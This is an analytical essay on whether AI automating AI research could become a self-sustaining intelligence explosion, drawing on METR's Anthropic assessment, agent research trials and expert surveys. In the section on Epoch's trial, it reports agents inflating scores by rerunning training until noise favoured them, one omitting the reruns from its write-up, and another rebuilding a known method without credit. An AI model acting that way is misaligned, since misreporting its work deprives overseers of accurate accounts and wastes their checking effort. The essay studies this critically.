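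Kaplan's disclosure is evidence against the extreme case, because some of Anthropic's models advanced the frontier without especially large training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

AI research can need a lot of computing power even when training runs are small. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other work. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of computing power would probably reduce the number of experiments first, so it could not be detected early from the size of finished models.

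Companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in an extended version of their condition but do not quantify it. It would make the whole loop stronger than the software loop alone, but slower, because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that the loop is already fairly strong. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times as high as before, with a 95% confidence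 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes had probably been important in late 2025.

The 1/(1 − product) rule lets us compare this estimate with the earlier ones. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which corresponds to a product of 0.4. That is lower than the 0.56 implied by a fourfold speed-up but well above Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. Naam wrote before METR's report, and one of his arguments was that there was no sign yet of an acceleration.

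A product of 0.4 may be too low, because the rule gives the pace after the feedback has had its full effect. Improvements take months to reach the next model, so a loop that has only doubled the pace so far could eventually triple it, or even lead to a self-sustaining acceleration.

The measured doubling could also have other causes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A change in training method can also double the pace without help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began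 to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to models trained to reason at length before answering.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended this by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The guess of 80% is therefore a well-informed outsider's judgement, and deserves more weight than a staff poll but less than a published measurement.

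OpenAI's data show an even sharper change, on a different measure. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so more or better code in the training data could account for some of the improvement. Larger training runs would also lower the score. The acceleration looks real, but these figures do not show how much of it came from AI doing research.

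### Narrow and broad capability

A feedback loop requires AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, in contrast to the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. The narrow capability could accelerate without the broad ones doing so, especially if progress came mainly in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems every week but still be of limited use in running a hospital.

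Since METR's measurements rely on tasks that are easy to check, the doubling at Anthropic may apply mostly to such tasks. It would still strengthen the feedback loop if AI research is itself easy to check, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would think ten times faster and never stop.

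His comparison works best for small improvements to code, which a computer can test in minutes. Testing a new neural network design may require a long and expensive training run, which faster thinking does not shorten. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, and this could produce a brief spurt of progress. For example, if AI could improve only one of two training steps that each use half of the computing power, training could become at most twice as efficient, a gain worth about 4.5 ECI points.

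The spurt could also spread beyond easily checked fields. An AI system that is good only at optimising benchmarks might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Naam expects superhuman ability in easily checked fields but doubts that it will carry over to others without a major conceptual breakthrough. Nobody has yet measured how much ability carries over from one kind of field to the other.

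### When the loop could become strong enough

In mid-2026 the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but perhaps by less than a factor of two. A critic who concludes that it will never be strong enough needs a reason for it to stop strengthening. Possible reasons include a shortage of computers for experiments and research that AI cannot learn to judge. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, but was not confident about this. The loop's weakness in 2026 is therefore better evidence for a later intelligence explosion than for none at all.

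How much later is unclear, because nobody has measured the product at two points in time with the same method. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if AI were doing all the research by then, the acceleration would sustain itself on a fixed supply of computers only if the return to research were above 1. If the return is 2, it could become self-sustaining while people still do much of the work.

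Political opposition could delay the process however strong the loop is. Local objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and fewer data centres would mean fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much computing power they use for training. Forecasters could use those figures to tell whether the threshold is closer to 7% or to 20%, which they would need to know before predicting when a self-sustaining acceleration would begin.

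## Trials of AI agents as researchers

Data from inside AI companies mix the work of AI with the work of the people directing it. To test how far AI can get alone, several groups have given whole research problems to agents, AI systems that plan and act for hours or days without help, and compared the results with what people achieved. METR (2026) points out that people mostly report the successes when they describe AI's contributions to research, a problem that controlled trials also avoid.

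### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI asked two models to match a human invention they had never seen, a training method called SDPO from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Language models often learn to program by attempting tasks and receiving a score, which shows that an attempt failed but not why. SDPO also uses written feedback such as error messages. The model reads the feedback, works out how it should have answered, and trains itself towards that answer.

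*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong older training method and asked them to invent a better one without internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain that SDPO, a newer method, made over the older one. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing.

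Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), while Sol omitted its reruns from its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything such an agent reports, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

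Before finishing its write-up, Epoch tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper itself. Still, no model in any version of the test matched the original score. The agents therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

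The trial's only human comparison is a published success. Failed projects rarely become papers, so nobody knows how many research groups have spent 3,000 GPU-hours on a new training method and ended up with nothing. A typical group might also have scored close to zero. Epoch's result is good evidence that agents can't produce first-rate research on demand, but weak evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

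### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a prediction model no longer resemble the data it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, acting as conference reviewers.

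The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But one agent, which had planned about 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea looked promising. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind would work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according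 to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

The agents reviewed their own drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. Their reviews raised many of the objections that the experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could train research agents on an AI reviewer's verdicts, and progress could then be quick. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

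A repeat of one of the trials used GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, so underspending does not explain the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the questions. Some members of the team had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, which they disclose. Such bias could lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but probably not a good one, and any reader can check that a conclusion rests on six small tests. A more serious limitation is that the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Unless Epoch had an unrestricted version, the same limits may help explain the 2%.

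### When agents beat researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much better result from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results.

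For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do it. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost about $130 over that time, not counting the GPUs, while a researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea.

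This comparison favors the agents. The researchers had one attempt each and could not test it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If random variation typically moved a score by one point, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 points too high. For three of the faults, no human idea both reduced the fault and preserved the model's general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct. But the agents' gains were not just luck, because their methods also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

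The usual explanation for such a success, that the agents had a score to improve, is incomplete, because Epoch's agents also had one and failed. Epoch's agents did not lack computing power either, since they were allowed about 40 times the 75 GPU-hours that 150 half-hour training runs take. The clearest difference is that the successful agents had to beat an untested idea from a day's work, while Epoch's had to beat a finished method that a research team had refined and published. The successful agents also kept close to the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one known approach. Varying a known approach is often enough to fix a familiar fault, but SDPO was valuable because it was new.

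Chen and colleagues also ran the feedback loop on a small scale, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on their test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent new methods. Even so, Sonnet 5 did useful work on a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour.

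### Judging research proposals

When experiments are slow, a researcher has to choose carefully which ones to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs on which they had strong judgements. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

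With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 was therefore clearly worse than the researchers and only just distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The drop may be noise, but the results show no sign of improvement.

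The researchers' preferences may be wrong. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which would succeed, and a commenter on *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Assuming the researchers' preferences are right, the table shows how often the best proposal would win if a laboratory held a knockout tournament, with a judge comparing two proposals at a time.

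| Number of proposals | Judge right 77% of the time | Judge right 60% of the time | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | 46% | 22% | 13% |
| 32 | 27% | 8% | 3% |

Poor judgement did little harm to Chen and colleagues' agents because a laboratory can run all 32 experiments when each takes half an hour. It would be a serious handicap in choosing how to train the next leading model if each experiment takes a month and a large share of the laboratory's computers, since most of the experiments the weaker judge chose would be wasted.

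### Measurements of everyday work

METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, is now mainly of historical interest. METR's later estimates, though imprecise, point to a modest gain, and the models have changed a lot since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

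More capable models still have some of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Estimates of the feedback loop that use the ECI to measure ability could therefore miss a difference that matters a lot in research.

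### Famous problems in mathematics

Bloom and colleagues found that each unit of research effort achieves less than it used to, and Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In mathematics, AI has recently solved many problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

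The problems solved with AI include some of the hardest-looking in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof produced with AI settled it in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes the announcement of a proof made with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Finding counterexamples can be easier than building a theory, but by djbinder's count they made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

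The solutions also took little computing time. In October OpenAI released answers to 90 of the top 500 problems at once. Mathematicians had spent whole careers on some problems of this kind. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI used a high-end model for an average of about three hours of computing on each question.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that progress slows because people have already found most of the ideas. In mathematics, people had failed to find many good ideas.

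It is weaker evidence against Bloom and colleagues' finding that each further step takes more effort. A new kind of researcher could quickly solve all the problems it can handle and then slow down, as people did, when only the harder ones remain. Six months of results can't show whether the other 68 problems on the list will take AI another year or much longer. But if AI keeps improving, the range of problems it can solve will keep growing, which was never true of the people in the historical data.

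### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at AI research, as it did at mathematics, because results in both are easy to check. AI improved so fast at mathematics largely because developers could train it on problems whose answers a computer can verify. Developers can also test whether a new training method gives a better model for the same computing power, so the same kind of training should produce good AI researchers.

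An older objection to this view has not held up well. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, written in early 2026, examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had helped with four recent improvements, but people had made the deepest ones. For example, the Muon training algorithm, invented in October 2024, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. On this view, agents find only the easier improvements. The mathematician Terence Tao thought much the same about AI in mathematics at the time, but later developments in the field have made his view outdated.

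A better reply is that ideas in AI research can't be checked as quickly or with as much certainty as proofs. In six days an agent can run 288 half-hour experiments one after another, but only three that take two days each. Experimental scores also contain random error, so agents in both Epoch's trial and Chen and colleagues' tried to win by repeating the same run, a tactic that would not work with a false proof. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and so make AI look better than it is at messier work.

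The reply shows that training AI researchers would cost more than training AI mathematicians, but not that it can't be done. Long proofs also require judgement, because a mathematician must choose among many approaches long before knowing whether any of them works, and models learned to do that. If a complete research project cost $5,000, developers could produce 100,000 of them as training material for $500 million, which a leading AI company could afford, and the projects could run in parallel.

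Scoring the projects would be harder. A program can easily recognise a better score on a fixed benchmark, but none can reliably tell whether a paper asks a worthwhile question or draws the right conclusion from its data. If developers trained agents to satisfy an unreliable judge, the agents would probably learn to write convincing papers instead of doing better research. The inflated write-ups in Epoch's trial suggest this is a real danger. Patel is probably right about the large part of AI research that aims to improve a measurable score, but too optimistic about the rest.

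### How long the failures will matter

As long as AI's judgement lags behind its engineering, these trials give a reason to expect full automation of AI research later than mathematical results alone would suggest. Researchers interviewed by Owen (2024) in *Automation of AI R&D* likewise expected AI to take over engineering before it took over idea generation.

The lag doesn't prevent AI from speeding up research, because people can supply the judgement. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a level it defines as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A laboratory with such assistants can try many more ideas, until its researchers can't keep up with reading and checking the results.

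The number of years this will take is much harder to estimate, because a trial of one generation of models quickly goes out of date. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Within months, Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch also can't repeat its trial unchanged, because newer models already know about SDPO, so it will need a new invention each time.

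Judgement has not shown a similar jump so far, but the two TASTE tests were less than three months apart. A critic can cite these results against full automation in 2026, but they are very weak evidence about 2028.

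## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In a 2016 survey, half of the machine-learning researchers who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion thought it was probably wrong. The share was almost the same in 2023, although researchers by then expected human-level AI much sooner.

### Machine-learning authors

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Each received a random selection of questions, and 232 judged an argument about what would happen if AI systems did nearly all research and development. According to the argument, improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback "could cause technological progress to become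 more than an order of magnitude faster".

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in October 2023. They received 2,778 replies from authors at six conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%, but again put this question to only a few hundred people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the breakdown of the 2023 answers.

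| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 answers) | 2023 (299 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

With so few answers, most of these percentages could be off by about five points, so the two rounds are indistinguishable. The median answer in a 2022 round was the same, about an even chance.

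The argument is easier to accept than many singularity forecasts, because its conclusion is only that progress "could" become ten times faster, with no duration specified. A researcher who agrees with Thorstad that growth can't continue over many orders of magnitude could still expect a tenfold burst. But the argument also covers technology in general, so someone who expects clinical trials and factories to slow progress in most fields could reject it and still believe that AI itself will improve explosively. The answers are therefore only a rough guide to how many researchers accept the critics' objections.

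Other participants estimated how fast things would change after human-level AI, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These were the median answers in 2023:

| After human-level AI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

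The typical respondent expected a dramatic speed-up eventually but doubted it would be sudden. The typical respondent was therefore closer to the critics who predict a slow rise than to those who predict none.

The answers about speed also barely changed with recent progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, but all the medians in the table stayed the same. Researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT and its rivals that human-level AI would arrive sooner, but not that it would then take off faster.

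The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, participants asked to name the year when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The date was 2047 when the question was about automating every task, and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. In 2016, respondents expected machines to beat people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of AI research, the job that matters most for the feedback loop, 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied.

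The 2023 survey also has some evidence on bottlenecks. Participants imagined the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI most, and that halving researchers' effort was among the changes that would have slowed it least. This suggests that many would expect extra AI researchers to run short of computing power. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

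### Forecasts since 2025

In August 2025 METR (2025) published a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

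They then supposed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from disagreement about how soon AI could do such research. Even on this assumption, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, so they presumably expected something like the critics' bottlenecks to limit it.

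The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration in AI. But with so few participants, one person changing their mind could noticeably shift a median.

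In *Import AI 455*, Clark (May 2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30% by 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends.

The newest comparable survey questioned members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

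| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Technological improvement speeds up dramatically within two years of human-level AI | 20% |
| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| Clark, 2026 | AI can build its own successor without people, by the end of 2028 | at least 60% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, before 2100 | 80% |

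### Why the numbers aren't comparable

Clark's forecast is about automation rather than speed, and an AI could build its successor unaided but take as long as people do now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. Progress could also triple while people still do part of the work. One person could therefore accept both Clark's 60% and the pilot's 20%. If the system Clark describes appeared in December 2028, it would be too late to cause two years of rapid growth before 2029.

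LEAP's definition of AGI is much broader than skill at AI research. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. With an 80% chance that it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

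Still, some of the disagreement is real. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Building a leading model involves months of such work, so anyone who shares that forecast should think Clark's date is too early.

Survey organisers can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported one LEAP result as a 23% probability, but panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would choose a particular scenario. The institute later corrected the report.

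Specialists also disagree about what "intelligence explosion" means. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) told their interviewees that it meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human help. An AI that doubled its own ability every month would satisfy the last two definitions but not the first.

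### Has it already begun?

The claims that Altman, Musk and Hassabis made in 2026 are even harder to test. Altman announced the singularity, which The Week describes as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Hassabis's word "foothills" implies only that the singularity is near.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers several definitions of the singularity and finds that none has been met. People have not merged with machines, and they can still switch AI off. To test Good's definition, which requires a machine that far surpasses any human, he uses ten tasks from a bet about AGI and finds that AI can do at most two. He doubts that a singularity will come this decade, if any single moment ever deserves the name.

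His case is strong against Good's version but weaker against von Neumann's looser idea. People who can switch a system off can control it, but they may not be able to follow what it is doing or how fast it is changing.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could identify the moment. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing anything unusual. If he is right, life would seem normal whether or not anything had begun, so its normality is poor evidence against Altman, and the comparison doesn't support him either. Bostrom also thinks current models still lack something important, and likens them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

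Anthropic uses the narrower term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Clark, its co-founder, can accept that and still say that the world is in the early stages of a singularity, because he uses "singularity" more loosely.

### Selection and commercial interest

Altman, Musk and Clark help run companies that benefit if investors expect AI to improve quickly. To study how views differ between such companies and universities, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. However, in 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth, citing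 technical constraints.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that contributes substantially to building the best models. Academics more often saw major obstacles. Some interviewees pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Company staff replied that they had seen, from the inside, one sceptical argument after another fail.

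Academics have incentives too. One said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Discounting the companies' views while treating academic opinion as neutral would therefore be a mistake. The interviews also do not show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement.

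The surveys of authors have a better sample, and checks found no participation bias large enough to change the results much. But most of their respondents work outside the leading companies and can't see unreleased models.

Commercial interest can't explain all of the concern. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who work at universities and non-profit institutes. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for an intelligence explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it suggests that one is possible. The author list shows that prominent academics share the concern, but not how many do, because people who disagree don't sign such papers.

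### Forecasts that AI overtook

Survey respondents have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2023, machine-learning researchers estimated that AI would have a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. Three years later, AI had solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

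AI reached or came close to some shorter-term forecasts almost at once. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. By a commenter's count, this was 5 problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

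A good forecasting record on other subjects seems to help little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 8% in METR's pilot to the experts' 20%.

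Both figures may already be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, just after the pilot's baseline period. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025, or 1.4 times with all developers included. Multiplying the two estimates gives a pace of three to four times the baseline at Anthropic and a little under three times across the industry. The comparison is rough because the pilot defined progress by models' economic value instead of benchmark scores. The pace would also have to last for two years, though the pilot's question doesn't require AI to have caused the acceleration.

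Individuals, unlike the panels, have predicted advances too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Marcus notes that Musk promised AGI by 2025. The panels' record is still a reason to expect AI research to be automated earlier than they forecast. It is a much weaker reason to expect a sudden take-off afterwards, because nobody can yet check forecasts of what follows human-level AI.

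Surveys can show what specialists believe and how far they disagree, but they can't establish whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. That depends on the return to research and on how much AI adds to research effort, and few respondents had access to the companies' figures for either. In 2023, only 23% of machine-learning authors rated the argument for an intelligence explosion quite unlikely to be correct, and only 9% rated it quite likely. Most specialists evidently don't regard the objections as decisive, but their answers provide no independent evidence of when a singularity would occur.
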